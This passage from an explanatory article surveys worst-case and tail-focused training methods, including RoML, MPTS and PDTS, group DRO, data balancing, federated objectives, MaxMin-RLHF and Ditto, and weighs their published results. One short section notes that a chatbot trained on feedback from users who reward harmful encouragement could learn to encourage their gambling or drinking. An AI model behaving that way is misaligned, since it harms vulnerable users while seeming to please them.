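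| Robot, what varies, base algorithm | CVaR without RoML | CVaR with RoML | Mean without RoML | Mean with RoML |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half-cheetah, mass, VariBAD | 1,072 | 1,259 | 1,558 | 1,581 |
| Half-cheetah, body, VariBAD | 835 | 935 | 1,616 | 1,582 |
| Humanoid, mass, VariBAD | 1,283 | 1,378 | 1,645 | 1,580 |
| Ant, body, VariBAD | 1,365 | 1,368 | 1,476 | 1,472 |
| Half-cheetah, mass, PEARL | 1,115 | 1,186 | 1,726 | 1,553 |
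| Half-cheetah, body, PEARL | 800 | 808 | 1,655 | 1,437 |

The first row shows the best outcome one could hope for, since CVaR rose by 17% and the mean rose too. Greenberg and colleagues suggest that practice on difficult tasks may sometimes be a better way to learn.

The last row shows the opposite. The worst-served 5% of tasks gained eight points, or 1%, while the mean fell by 218, or 13%. Without RoML, the mean was 1,655 and the worst-served 5% averaged 800, so the other 95% averaged 1,700. With RoML, that average fell to 1,470. In total, the better-served tasks lost about 550 points for every point the worst-served tasks gained. Only someone who follows something close to the pure worst-case rule could prefer that result.

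A developer in that position would do better to change the base algorithm. Replacing PEARL with plain VariBAD on the same tasks raises CVaR from 800 to 835 and lowers the mean by only 39 points. Adding RoML to VariBAD then raises CVaR by another 100 points and lowers the mean by 34. The count of 18 out of 18 is little help in deciding whether to use the method in a given case, because the drop in the mean varied so much.

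RoML can also add little when ordinary training does little harm to the worst cases. In the ant experiments, the worst 5% of ant bodies already achieved 92% of the mean return with ordinary training.

Policies trained with RoML also behaved differently. The humanoid handled a heavy body by leaning forward and letting gravity pull it along. When ten properties varied, the sampler learned to concentrate on those with the largest effect on the return.

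The direct method failed badly on the half-cheetah. When mass varied, its CVaR was 38 and its mean 113, so it had hardly learned to run. Longer training didn't help, which suggests slow learning wasn't the only problem. Greenberg and colleagues think the cause may be the small number of tasks left in each batch. With α = 0.05, a batch of 20 tasks leaves only one to learn from.

They also tested a simpler method, a naive sampler that recorded the worst five of the first 100 tasks and trained only on those from then on. In one of the environments with ten varying properties, its CVaR was 1,340, below both RoML's 1,697 and ordinary training's 1,536. Early in training, the policy does badly for reasons that soon disappear, and the hardest tasks keep changing, so five fixed tasks represent them poorly.

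### What RoML needs to know and control

All of these results come from simulators, where RoML's requirements are easy to meet. The developer must know how often each task occurs, since the importance weights depend on those frequencies. If a company underestimates how many of its clients are in hot climates, RoML will optimize for the wrong tail of tasks.

The developer must also be able to choose the training tasks. Greenberg and colleagues point out that this is often possible outside simulators too, for instance by choosing the roads and hours for training a driver. It is harder with live clients, because running an unfinished controller more often at the plants where it does worst would hurt the clients the method is meant to protect. The method seems best suited to training in simulation before deployment, such as in the simulated facilities that Luo and colleagues propose for cooling.

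How well RoML works also depends on the family of distributions it can sample tasks from. In the tests where mass varied, it could shift its sampling towards heavy robots or light ones, but not both. If the hardest tasks had been at the two extremes, shifting in either direction would have helped little. A developer could choose a more flexible family, but would then have more to estimate from each batch.

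RoML is harder still to apply to tasks without a natural numerical description. A plant has a size and a climate, so RoML can infer that a slightly larger plant in a slightly hotter place will probably be difficult too. Chatbot users don't fall on a scale like that. Greenberg and colleagues say that such cases would need a meaningful way to represent tasks as numbers, which they leave to future work.

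RoML also helped outside reinforcement learning, on a toy problem in which a model has to fit a wave from ten points. The sampler learned that waves with a large amplitude were the hardest, that frequency mattered somewhat, and that the starting point didn't matter. RoML again gave lower losses in the tail than ordinary training or the direct method.

### Predicting which tasks are hard

More recent methods try to judge individual tasks without running them. One of these, Model Predictive Task Sampling (MPTS) by Wang and colleagues, trains a small model alongside the policy, using the record of past tasks and results. Before each round, the developer draws a pool of candidate tasks, and the small model predicts the policy's loss on each one and how uncertain that prediction is. MPTS scores each candidate by a weighted sum of the predicted loss and the uncertainty, trains the policy on those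 with the highest scores, and adds the new results to the record.

The score includes uncertainty so that the policy also visits tasks about which little is known. The size of the pool roughly determines the robustness level. For example, if the developer picks 16 tasks from a pool of 32, training concentrates on the worst half.

The direct method would have to run all 32 tasks and discard half of the results. On a simulated walking robot, this made training take about 35% longer than ordinary training. In a later test on the same robot, MPTS added about 7%. The time saved by using MPTS should grow as α shrinks, because at α = 0.05 the direct method discards 19 runs for each one it uses.

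The predictions are rough. In a toy problem, their correlation with the true losses was between 0.4 and 0.8 and declined as training went on. In a simulated moon-landing game, it settled at about 0.3. That is apparently enough to be useful, since MPTS only has to pick a harder-than-average group of tasks.

*Fast and Robust* (Qu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) addresses a weakness in MPTS. A larger task pool can make the policy worse, even though it contains more hard tasks. As the pool grows, the highest-scoring tasks all come from the same small region around the hardest task, so the policy trains on near-identical tasks and forgets the others. With a pool eight times the size of the batch, performance on one of the walking tasks collapsed.

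Their method, Posterior and Diversity Synergized Task Sampling (PDTS), scores a group of tasks higher when the tasks are far apart. It also replaces the weighted sum of loss and uncertainty with a single random draw from the small model's range of plausible predictions, so the developer no longer has to tune the weights. The policy still explores because an uncertain task sometimes gets a high draw by chance. With these changes, PDTS can use a pool 64 times as large as the batch.

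Both papers include a comparison with RoML on two half-cheetah environments, with PEARL as the base algorithm. Qu and colleagues report these values of CVaR for the worst 5% of tasks:

| What varies | PEARL alone | With RoML | With MPTS | With PDTS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Body | 847 | 855 | 945 | 993 |
| Mass | 1,118 | 1,197 | 1,209 | 1,296 |

PDTS beat RoML by 16% when body varied and by 8% when mass varied. The standard errors are between 26 and 59, so the 12-point difference between MPTS and RoML in the second row could easily be due to chance. The gains over RoML didn't seem to come with a lower average. Wang and colleagues found that MPTS kept the mean close to that of ordinary training, and that its mean on the mass tasks was about 10% above RoML's.

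The table is also a check on the original results. RoML gained 8 and 79 points over PEARL here, close to the 8 and 71 that Greenberg and colleagues reported. But RoML did worst with PEARL as its base. With VariBAD, it gained 100 and 187 points in the same two environments, and these comparisons don't show whether the newer methods would still be ahead with that base.

PDTS also gives developers less control than RoML. With a pool 64 times the size of the batch, it concentrates on roughly the worst 1.6% of candidates, and Qu and colleagues describe the result as nearly worst-case optimisation. A developer with good reasons to choose α = 0.1 can set it directly in RoML, but in PDTS they would have to shrink the pool, and the diversity credit would make the match approximate.

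### Predictions that arrive one step late

*Bridging Risk Approximation Gaps in Model Predictive Task Sampling via In-Context Modeling* (Wen, Tao and colleagues, 2026) identifies another source of error. The small model learns how hard each task was for the last round's policy. By the time its predictions are used to choose tasks, training has already changed the policy and may have changed how the tasks rank by difficulty. The mismatch is proportional to the size of each training step, and more data can't remove it.

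Their version trains the small model to predict the next round's results from the latest ones, using pairs of consecutive recent rounds and giving older pairs less weight. The method needs no extra runs of the policy, and training on the walking robot took 8% longer than ordinary training.

They compared six methods. The table shows four of them, with results for the worst 10% of tasks averaged over ten seeds. Higher is better, even when the numbers are negative.

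| Simulated task | Ordinary training | Direct method, worse half kept | MPTS | Wen and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half-cheetah, target speed | −209.9 | −195.5 | −184.0 | −180.2 |
| Walking robot, target speed | −34.2 | −26.0 | −27.9 | −1.5 |
| Reaching arm, target position | −31.1 | −26.5 | −33.2 | −27.8 |
| Moon landing, engine strength | 185.5 | 96.8 | 251.8 | 265.8 |
| Robot arm, joint properties | 70.1 | 72.9 | 75.7 | 78.3 |

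The newest method leads in four of the five rows. The gains are clearest for the walking robot and the moon landing, but many of the differences are small compared with the noise. For the reaching arm, the direct method did best and MPTS did slightly worse than ordinary training, though chance could explain all the differences in that row.

The direct method did much better here than in Greenberg and colleagues' experiments, probably because it keeps half of the tasks instead of one in 20. It still did far worse than ordinary training on the moon landing tasks. These differ in the strength of the lander's main engine, and some engines may be too weak for any policy to land well. Wang and colleagues suggest that choosing tasks purely by how badly they go wastes practice on such cases. The method would also waste practice on the failing chiller that scores −20 under every controller.

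Qi Wang co-wrote all three papers, so these results come from closely related teams. The robots in the comparisons above were simulated, as were the tests that Qu and colleagues describe as "physical robotics". They also ran two tests with simulated robots that worked from camera images, with varying lighting or goal locations, and PDTS again had the best results in the tail. Their method assumes that similar tasks are similarly difficult, which they acknowledge may not always be true.

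Wen and colleagues also tested their method on a language model, the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3-4B-Base. They trained it on Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers by arithmetic to reach a target. On the harder of two test sets, the model solved 55.7% of the puzzles with their method, compared with 51.1% when it trained on randomly chosen puzzles and 53.8% with the best competing method.

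But the goal of that experiment was faster learning, not protection for the worst-off. The sampler was designed to select puzzles that the model would solve about half the time, and the researchers reported only average accuracy. The training method compares several attempts at the same puzzle, so the model learns nothing from a puzzle it always fails. A developer who wanted to help a language model's worst-served users would face this problem, because the model may learn least from the requests it handles worst.

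## Tail objectives for classifiers, federated learning and language models

In a simulator, a developer can create more of the hard tasks, but someone training an image classifier or a chatbot usually has a fixed set of examples and can only change how much each one counts. Making a small group's examples count more helps less than one might expect, because a large neural network can memorize those examples and still do badly on new cases from that group.

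### Giving the worst group more weight

Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, studied classifiers whose training data come in known groups. One of their tests, Waterbirds, has 4,795 training photographs of birds pasted onto new backgrounds. Most water birds appear over water and most land birds over land, so a network can label most of the photographs correctly from the background alone. Such a network fails on water birds over land, which account for only 56 of the training photographs. A pattern like this, which holds for most examples but not all, is a *spurious correlation*.

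Each group here plays the part of a client. *Group distributionally robust optimisation* (group DRO) looks for the model with the lowest loss on its worst group:

$$\min_\theta \max_g L_g(\theta)$$

where $L_g$ is the average loss in group $g$. The training program keeps a weight $q_g$ for each group, and the weights add up to 1. At each step, it multiplies every weight by a factor that grows with the group's current loss, and rescales:

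$$q_g \leftarrow \frac{q_g\, e^{\eta L_g}}{\sum_h q_h\, e^{\eta L_h}}$$

It then takes an ordinary training step on the weighted loss $\sum_g q_g L_g$. The number η sets how fast the weights change. Suppose two groups start with equal weights and have constant losses of 0.2 and 1.0. With η = 0.1, the worse-off group has 52% of the weight after one step, 69% after ten and 98% after 50. Normally, the extra weight brings the worse-off group's loss down.

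An earlier version of the method picked the single worst group at every step. Sagawa and colleagues found this version unstable in some settings, and shifting the weights gradually helped. The procedure takes less than 5% longer than ordinary training.

### Why the weights can stop mattering

CelebA, another of their tests, has 162,770 training photographs of celebrities. The task is to classify each person's hair as blond or dark, and only 1,387 of the photographs show blond men. The table gives the accuracy on the worst group.

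| How closely the network may fit the data | Average training: training photographs | Average training: new photographs | Group DRO: training photographs | Group DRO: new photographs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usual settings | 99.9% | 41.1% | 100% | 41.1% |
| Strong penalty on large parameters | 40.4% | 37.8% | 93.4% | 86.7% |
| Training stopped early | 14.2% | 25.0% | 85.1% | 88.3% |

With the usual settings, group DRO made no difference. Both networks classified almost every training photograph correctly, so every group's loss was close to zero, and so was any weighted average of those losses. Changing the weights therefore gave the network nothing further to correct. It had presumably memorised the individual photographs of blond men without learning to recognise their hair colour.

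The second row shows why *regularisation*, which limits how closely a network can fit its data, helps. The researchers made the penalty on large parameters a thousand times stronger than usual. Neither network could then get every training photograph right, and the objective affected where the errors fell. The network trained on the average made many of its errors in the smallest groups, where they hardly affect the average.

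When the researchers tuned the settings of both methods, group DRO raised accuracy on the worst group from 47.8% to 88.9%, while average accuracy fell from 94.9% to 92.9%. The strong penalty didn't work for the language task they tried, but stopping training early did.

Small groups remain at a disadvantage even then. On Waterbirds with a strong penalty, accuracy was 15.4 points lower on new photographs than on training ones in the smallest group, but only 1.0 point lower in the largest. Sagawa and colleagues therefore added $C/\sqrt{n_g}$ to each group's loss, where $n_g$ is the group's size. With $C$ = 2, this adds 0.27 for a group of 56 and 0.03 for a group of 3,498, so the program treats the small group as worse off than its training loss suggests. Accuracy on the worst group rose from 84.6% to 90.5%, while average accuracy fell by about three points. With $C$ = 4, the correction was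 too large and larger groups did worse.

In *Understanding Why Generalized Reweighting Does Not Improve Over ERM*, Zhai, Dan and colleagues (2022) proved that, under certain conditions, training on weighted examples produces the same model as empirical risk minimisation (ERM), which minimises the unweighted average loss.

A tiny case illustrates the reason. Take a linear model with three parameters, all starting at zero, and two training examples. The majority example has inputs (1, 1, 0) and a target of 1, and the minority example has inputs (0, 1, 1) and a target of −1. Whatever the weights, each training step adds some multiple of these two lists to the parameters, which therefore always have the form

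$$a\,(1,1,0) + b\,(0,1,1) = (a,\; a+b,\; b)$$

Fitting both examples requires $2a + b = 1$ and $a + 2b = -1$. The only solution is $a = 1$ and $b = -1$, so the parameters end at (1, 0, −1) whatever weight each example has. A larger weight on the minority example only makes the model fit it sooner.

Zhai and colleagues extend this to very wide neural networks and to example weights that change during training, as in group DRO. They also prove that a penalty changes the outcome only if it is strong enough to clearly worsen the fit to the training data, which agrees with the table.

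Their proofs assume a linear or extremely wide network and very long training, and real networks don't always behave as the proofs predict. On Waterbirds with the usual settings, group DRO raised accuracy on the worst group from 60.0% to 76.9%, even though the networks trained with and without it both fitted the training data perfectly.

### Simply balancing the groups

A much cruder method is to cut every group at random to the size of the smallest one, then train as usual. On Waterbirds, this keeps 224 of the 4,795 photographs, 56 from each of the four groups. In *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy*, Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues (2021) compared this method with group DRO on the two image tests and two public text tests. In MultiNLI, a model decides whether one sentence contradicts another, and in CivilComments, it flags toxic online comments.

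| Worst-group accuracy | Average training | Balanced subset | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | 79.7% | 85.6% | 86.9% |
| Waterbirds | 85.5% | 89.1% | 87.1% |
| MultiNLI | 67.6% | 68.9% | 78.0% |
| CivilComments | 61.3% | 71.8% | 69.9% |
| Mean | 73.5% | 78.8% | 80.5% |

Group DRO clearly beat balancing only on MultiNLI. The misleading pattern in that dataset is that sentences with words like "never" are more often contradictions. The pattern affects only a small part of the data, so a network still has to learn the real task. Idrissi and colleagues suspect that discarding most of the examples hurts more than removing the pattern helps.

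Elsewhere, balancing did about as well and trained seven times faster. It also depended much less on regularisation. When the researchers allowed only weak regularisation, balancing lost 1.5 points on average and group DRO lost 10.3. The theory explains this difference, because discarding examples, unlike weighting them, changes what the model has to fit.

Average training also did much better here than in Sagawa and colleagues' comparison, with 79.7% on CelebA instead of 47.8%. This is probably because Idrissi and colleagues tried more combinations of settings for each method and kept the one with the highest accuracy on the worst group in a separate validation set. Part of the benefit that people credit to a tail objective may therefore come from choosing the final model by its worst-group accuracy.

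That choice requires group labels in the validation set. When Idrissi and colleagues chose models by average accuracy instead, group DRO fell 14.9 points to 65.6%. Average training with a group-labelled validation set reached 73.5%. A developer who can label only some of the data should probably start with the validation set.

Newer comparisons haven't produced a clear winner. *SAGE* (2026) reports worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds of 89.9% for group DRO and 92.9% for a method that retrains only a network's last layer on a small balanced set. On CelebA the figures are 88.9% and 88.3%, a difference well within the noise.

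Both methods looked less dependable when Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, tested them with little data and very few minority examples, even for validation. Methods that first identify which features a network relies on, and then correct the network, generally did better. Choosing between models by their performance on the worst group was also unreliable with so few minority examples. In medicine, where the smallest groups may have a handful of patients, this seems to me a more serious obstacle than the choice of objective.

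If nobody has recorded the groups, a developer can still balance the *classes*, such as blond and dark hair. LaBonte, Hill and colleagues (2024), in *The Group Robustness is in the Details*, found that this can fail in two ways. Showing the network the rarer class more often helped at first on CelebA and CivilComments, but the benefit disappeared with longer training, probably because the network saw the same few minority examples so often that it memorised them. Cutting down the larger class hurt performance on Waterbirds. This discarded about 70% of the land birds and shrank the small group of land birds over water from 184 to about 56. Cutting the larger class only partly and then showing the rarer one more often worked best on Waterbirds and CivilComments.

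Weighting known groups also assumes that each group will be the same in use as it was in training. *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025) tested existing methods on minority groups that had changed, for example because they contained different species of bird. Most of the methods lost accuracy on the worst group, and on CelebA the accuracy of one fell by about 35%. The paper's own method, which also accounts for changes within each group, lost less accuracy.

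### Mislabelled examples in the tail

CVaR needs no group labels for training because it uses whichever examples have the highest losses. If a classifier's data has no record of groups or clients, each example must be treated as its own client. Its loss is then a single value rather than an average, so one wrong label can put it in the tail.

*DORO*, by the same four researchers as the theory of reweighting, showed how much damage this does. On COMPAS, a set of criminal records used to predict who will reoffend, CVaR did worse than training for the average, and its accuracy jumped up and down during training. CVaR became stable after the researchers removed the 1,000 examples, out of 5,049, that a model trained for the average fitted worst. When they then flipped 20% of the remaining labels at random, training for the average hardly suffered, but CVaR became poor and unstable again.

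The first half of that experiment is weaker evidence than it looks, because the hardest examples may include genuine minority cases as well as errors. Flipping the labels is a better test because the researchers knew which labels were wrong.

A few errors in the data can make up most of a small tail. The researchers guess that about 0.5% of CelebA's examples are outliers, and the smallest group they defined makes up about 0.8% of the photographs. If a developer set α to 0.8% and every outlier landed in the tail, outliers would fill 63% of it. This may be why the best results came from values of α much larger than the smallest group's share. Setting α to the size of the group a developer wants to protect is sound for scoring a finished system, but in training it can leave the network learning mostly from errors in the data.

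Their remedy drops the fraction ε of each batch with the highest losses and applies CVaR to the rest. On CelebA, accuracy on the worst group was 53.9% with training on average loss, 66.4% with CVaR and 72.2% with the trimmed version. On CivilComments, the corresponding figures were 64.6%, 63.9% and 68.0%. CVaR lowered average accuracy on CelebA from 95.0% to 82.8%, a much larger drop than group DRO caused in its own tests.

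Trimming can also remove the people it is meant to help. If blond men have higher losses than the mislabelled photographs, the program drops the blond men first. Accuracy on the worst group fell again once ε was too large. The researchers chose α, ε and the final model using group labels, so the results are better than a developer without them could expect. They tried several ways of choosing a model without group labels and found none satisfactory.

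Later work disagrees about how serious the problem is. *Distributionally Robust Optimization with Adversarial Data Contamination* (2025) criticises the trimming rule because it doesn't guarantee that training will converge, and shows that it can fail even to estimate a simple average from contaminated data. However, *Learning Credal Ensembles via Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2026) reports that giving high-loss examples more weight still helped when 10% or 20% of the labels were flipped in CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images. It helped more than giving extra weight to random examples.

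The explanation given there is that a mislabelled example has a high loss only at some points in training, while a minority example has one consistently. This is plausible, and it resembles the difference between a client that is occasionally served badly and one that consistently is. But the experiment tested the models on images from outside the training data, so it doesn't directly measure how a minority group fares.

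Without group labels, the results also vary a lot from one training run to the next. *Superclass-Guided Representation Disentanglement for Spurious Correlation Mitigation* (2025) reports that CVaR reached 73.1% accuracy on the worst group of Waterbirds, with a standard deviation of about 7 points, compared with 64.9% for training on the average loss. Both methods had an average accuracy of 90.7%. So CVaR can improve worst-group accuracy without lowering average accuracy, but it stays well short of the roughly 90% that methods with group labels achieve on the worst group.

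### When the data stay with each client

Hospitals often can't pool their patient records, and phone users may not want their messages on a company's server. In *federated learning*, a central server sends the current model to each client, such as a hospital or phone, which trains it briefly on its own data and sends back the parameter changes. The server then averages these changes. The standard method weights clients by how much data they have, so a hospital with 100,000 records counts as much as 100 clinics with 1,000 each.

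Federated learning suits tail objectives better than a collection of photographs without group labels does. Each client can calculate its own average loss, which is the value a tail objective needs, and report it without sending any records. Because the loss is averaged over the client's records, a single wrong label hardly changes it.

Researchers have proposed three main objectives. *Agnostic Federated Learning* (2019) trains for the worst possible mixture of the clients' data. *A Communication-efficient Algorithm with Linear Convergence for Federated Minimax Learning* (2022) writes this as

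$$\min_\theta \max_\lambda \sum_i \lambda_i R_i(\theta)$$

where $R_i$ is client $i$'s average loss and the weights $\lambda_i$ are at least zero and add up to 1. The worst mixture puts all the weight on the worst client, so this is group DRO with clients as the groups. The server raises the weights of clients with high losses, and combines their changes to the model using the new weights.

*Fair Resource Allocation in Federated Learning* (2019) borrows an idea from wireless networks, where many devices share limited capacity. Its objective, *q-fair federated learning*, is

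$$\min_\theta \sum_i \frac{p_i}{q+1}\, R_i(\theta)^{q+1}$$

where $p_i$ is the client's normal weight. Differentiating shows how it works, because each client's influence on the model becomes $p_i$ times $R_i^q$. At $q$ = 0, everyone has their normal influence. At $q$ = 1, a client with four times the loss has four times the influence, and at $q$ = 2 it has 16 times.

*Federated Learning with Superquantile Aggregation for Heterogeneous Data* (2021) uses CVaR, under the name superquantile. In each round, the server learns only from the worst-off share α of participating clients, as in the direct method for reinforcement learning. It averages those clients' changes to the model.

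The earlier example of a single number θ shows how these objectives affect the worst-off tenth of clients. The right value of θ is 1 for that tenth and 0 for everyone else, and the loss is the squared error.

| Objective | θ | Loss of the worst tenth | Loss of the others | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 0.10 | 0.81 | 0.01 | 0.09 |
| Superquantile, α = 0.5 | 0.20 | 0.64 | 0.04 | 0.10 |
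| q-fair, q = 1 | 0.32 | 0.46 | 0.11 | 0.14 |
| q-fair, q = 5 | 0.45 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.21 |
| Superquantile, α = 0.2 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Agnostic | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

In this example, the three objectives offer the same set of compromises and differ only in how a developer picks one. A developer who chooses α knows what share of clients the objective focuses on. The number $q$ doesn't correspond to a share of clients, and its effect depends on how widely the losses vary, so developers have to find a good value by trial and error.

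The objectives differ more when one client's data are corrupted. Suppose 999 phones have a loss of 0.2, and one phone with scrambled data has a loss of 5 that no model can reduce. With $q$ = 2, the broken phone gets 625 times the weight of any other, or 38% of the total. The agnostic objective would eventually give it all the weight. The superquantile at α = 0.2 limits it to five times its normal weight, or 0.5% of the total. *Distributionally Robust Federated Learning with Outlier Resilience* (2025) addresses distributional robustness and outliers together.

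The cap disadvantages very small minorities. If 1% of clients needed θ = 1, the superquantile at α = 0.2 would move θ to only 0.05 and leave those clients with a loss of 0.90. With $q$ = 1, θ would be 0.18 and their loss 0.68. No objective that uses only the losses can distinguish a small minority from a few broken phones.

A company also wants the model to work for clients who join later. The loss on a mixture of clients' data is the same mixture of their losses, so the agnostic objective limits the loss of any new client whose data resemble some mixture of the existing clients' data. The superquantile gives a similar guarantee if no existing client has more than 1/α times its normal weight in the mixture. Neither guarantee covers a new hospital whose patients are unlike those of the existing clients.

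*Fair Resource Allocation in Federated Learning* reports that q-fair training made accuracy more uniform across devices. Accuracy would also become more uniform if training only lowered it on the best devices, so a buyer should still ask for the average accuracy of the worst tenth of devices with and without q-fair training.

### Why one reward model follows the majority

To train a chatbot on preferences, developers usually show people pairs of replies, ask which is better, and fit a *reward model* to the answers. The standard version gives each reply a score $r$ and assumes that

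$$P(\text{A preferred to B}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

Suppose 90% of people always prefer reply A and 10% always prefer reply B. If the developer pools their answers, the best-fitting reward model gives A a 0.9 probability of being preferred, which means that A scores ln 9, or about 2.2, higher than B. The model can't represent that one person in ten always prefers B. It would fit the same scores if every person chose A nine times out of ten. As with pooled runs of a controller, lasting differences between people look like chance, and collecting more answers doesn't help.

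Training the chatbot then enlarges the majority's advantage. Developers normally maximise the reward minus β times a penalty for moving away from the original model. If the original model gave A and B equally often, the trained model gives A $9^{1/\beta}$ times as often as B. It gives A 90% of the time at β = 1 and about 99% at β = 0.5, so B nearly disappears even though a tenth of the people asked for it.

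*MaxMin-RLHF* (2024) (RLHF is reinforcement learning from human feedback) gives a formal proof that a single reward model can't represent diverse preferences adequately, and proposes an alternative in two stages. The developer first fits several reward models at once. The program assigns each person to the model that best predicts their choices, refits each model to the people assigned to it, and repeats until the groups settle. It then trains the chatbot for the group with the lowest expected reward:

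$$\max_\pi \min_u \; \mathbb{E}[r_u] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})$$

Here $r_u$ is the reward model for group $u$, π is the chatbot's policy, and the last term penalizes moving away from the original model. At each step, the program finds the group that currently does worst and improves the policy for it.

In a small demonstration, one group preferred positive replies and the other preferred short ones. The trained model wrote short, positive replies, which satisfied both groups. This case is easy because the two preferences don't conflict. If the groups want opposite things and the model can't tell who is asking, the best it can do for the worse-off group is to compromise, for instance by giving each group's preferred reply half the time.

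The groups' rewards are also hard to compare, because preferences between replies determine only differences in score. Adding 5 to every score in one group's reward model leaves its predicted choices unchanged but can change which group appears worst off. The developer needs a common zero, such as each group's score for the original model's replies, so that the objective compares each group's gain. Even then, one unit of reward may mean more to one group than to another.

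*Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF* (2024) avoids separate reward models. It builds on direct preference optimisation, which trains the chatbot itself to make the preferred reply in each pair more likely relative to the original model. The loss for a pair is

$$-\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log\frac{\pi(y_w)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w)} - \beta \log\frac{\pi(y_l)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l)}\right)$$

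where $y_w$ is the preferred reply, $y_l$ is the other one and σ is the same S-shaped function as in the reward model. The developer labels the groups in advance, averages this loss within each group and minimises the highest average. As in group DRO, the program gives more weight to groups with higher losses.

Every group starts with the same loss, ln 2 or about 0.69, so the comparison is fairer than one between separately fitted rewards. But some groups' losses can fall further than others. The loss on new pairs can fall to 0.20 for a group whose members agree 95% of the time, but only to 0.67 for a group split 60 to 40. The program would keep giving most of the weight to the divided group even though its loss could hardly fall any further, just as a worst-case objective concentrates on a plant with a failing chiller. The objective still doesn't account for the 40% minority within that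 group.

A large language model can probably memorise a few thousand preference pairs from a small group, so the lesson from image classifiers likely applies here too. A developer would need to stop training early and check each group on new pairs.

### Users who approve of the harm

No tail objective helps if the harmed users' feedback is positive, as it was in the simulations where 2% of users rewarded harmful encouragement. Grouping people by their preferences, as *MaxMin-RLHF* does, could make things worse. It might well find the gameable users, because their preferences differ so clearly from everyone else's. Since these users rate sound advice poorly, the method would then treat them as the worst-off group and train the model to encourage their gambling or drinking.

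## Adapting to each client, and limiting where a system is used

When clients need opposite things, a single policy can only compromise between them, whichever objective the developer trains it on. One solution is for the system to detect which client it is serving and adapt its behaviour. Another is to avoid using the system for clients or in conditions that it handles badly.

### Recognising a client takes time

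In the earlier example of a single number θ, 90% of clients need θ = 0 and 10% need θ = 1. The worst-case objective is minimized at θ = 0.5, which gives every client a loss of 0.25. Suppose each interaction gives the system a hint about which kind of client it has, and the hint is right 80% of the time. By Bayes' rule, each hint multiplies or divides by four the odds that the client needs θ = 1.

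A system trained for the average sets θ to the probability that the client belongs to the minority. The table shows how a minority client's loss falls as right hints outnumber wrong ones.

| Right hints minus wrong hints | Loss, if the minority is 10% of clients | Loss, if the minority is 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.81 | 0.98 |
| 1 | 0.48 | 0.92 |
| 2 | 0.13 | 0.74 |
| 3 | 0.02 | 0.37 |
| 4 | 0.00 | 0.08 |

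The system needs about five interactions on average to build a lead of three hints. Each tenfold drop in the minority's share adds roughly three interactions before the system recognises a minority client. This delay hardly matters for a cooling plant with a reading every five minutes, but it matters a lot for someone who uses a chatbot twice, or when one early mistake does lasting harm. Before the first hint, a client in the 10% minority has a loss of 0.81, over three times its loss under the cautious compromise.

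Some clients stay in the tail however long the system has to adapt to them. If the system was never trained on a client's kind, it may in effect give that kind a starting probability of zero, which no amount of evidence can raise. Other clients have a problem that the system can recognise but not fix, such as a plant with a failing chiller.

A developer can also combine caution with adaptation by starting every client at θ = 0.5 and adjusting from there. Each client's first loss is then 0.25, and a single right hint cuts the next loss to 0.04, so the caution raises the majority's loss only briefly. RoML is similar, since it builds on algorithms that already adapt to each task. Rufolo and colleagues also combine the two. Their model predicts a physical system's next responses from a short record of its past inputs and responses, without retraining, and they train it on the systems it predicts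 worst.

### Personal models in federated learning

Federated learning offers the most direct test of adaptation, because each client can have a model of its own. Li, Hu and colleagues (2020), in *Ditto*, proposed that client $k$ choose its personal model $v_k$ by solving

$$\min_{v_k}\; F_k(v_k) + \frac{\lambda}{2}\,\lVert v_k - w \rVert^2$$

where $F_k$ is the loss on the client's own data and $w$ is the shared model. With λ = 0 the client trains alone, and with a very large λ it just gets the shared model.

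They worked out the best λ for a simple case in which each client has $n$ noisy readings of one number. If no client's data are corrupted, the personal model is a weighted average of the client's own data and the shared model, and the client's own data get the weight

$$\frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2 + \sigma^2/n}$$

Here τ² is the variance between clients and σ² is the noise in one reading. This is the same factor $B$ that shrinks a client's estimated score towards the overall mean, and it has the same weakness when a distinct minority has few readings.

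On a handwriting task, Ditto reached an average accuracy of 83.4%, compared with 80.4% for the shared model and 62.8% for clients training alone. The standard deviation across devices was 9 points, down from 11 with the shared model. Ditto's advantage was larger when some devices had bad data. When half of the devices had wrong labels in a task using photographs of clothing, Ditto reached 93.7% on the other half. A method that gives high-loss devices more weight reached only 63.7%, because it concentrated on the devices with wrong labels.

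These averages don't show what happens to a client with very little data. In *Perplexity Predicts Protection*, Naseer, Azhar and colleagues (2026) split three text datasets among ten clients so unevenly that the smallest client had about 20 training examples. For the worst-off client, ordinary shared training did far better than training alone, and Ditto recovered only 4% to 12% of that difference. Making λ a hundred times larger barely helped.

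The main score tests each client's model on all clients' texts, which favours a shared model. Even on each client's own held-back texts, Ditto recovered 0%, −22% and 23% of the difference across the three datasets, so it gave no dependable benefit there either. A clinic with 20 labelled records should probably use the shared model.

Among clients with more data, the results depend on the method. *From Classifier Heads to Encoder Prototypes* (Dehghanpour, Noori and colleagues, 2026) compared ten methods on image tasks split among 20 simulated clients. The figures below are averages over 11 set-ups, and the third column is CVaR at α = 0.2.

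| Method | Mean accuracy | Worst-off fifth of clients | Worst client |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline, shared except for the last layer | 83.4% | 79.0% | 77.0% |
| FedBABU, tuned further for each client | 87.6% | 73.8% | 55.3% |
| HDC-FL, shared among similar clients | 88.1% | 84.4% | 82.1% |

FedBABU raised mean accuracy by four points but lowered the worst client's accuracy by almost 22 points. HDC-FL, Dehghanpour and colleagues' own method, raised both. It groups clients whose last layers are similar, averages the rest of the network within each group, and gives each client a blend of the group averages. A client with little data can therefore benefit from the training of similar clients, if there are any.

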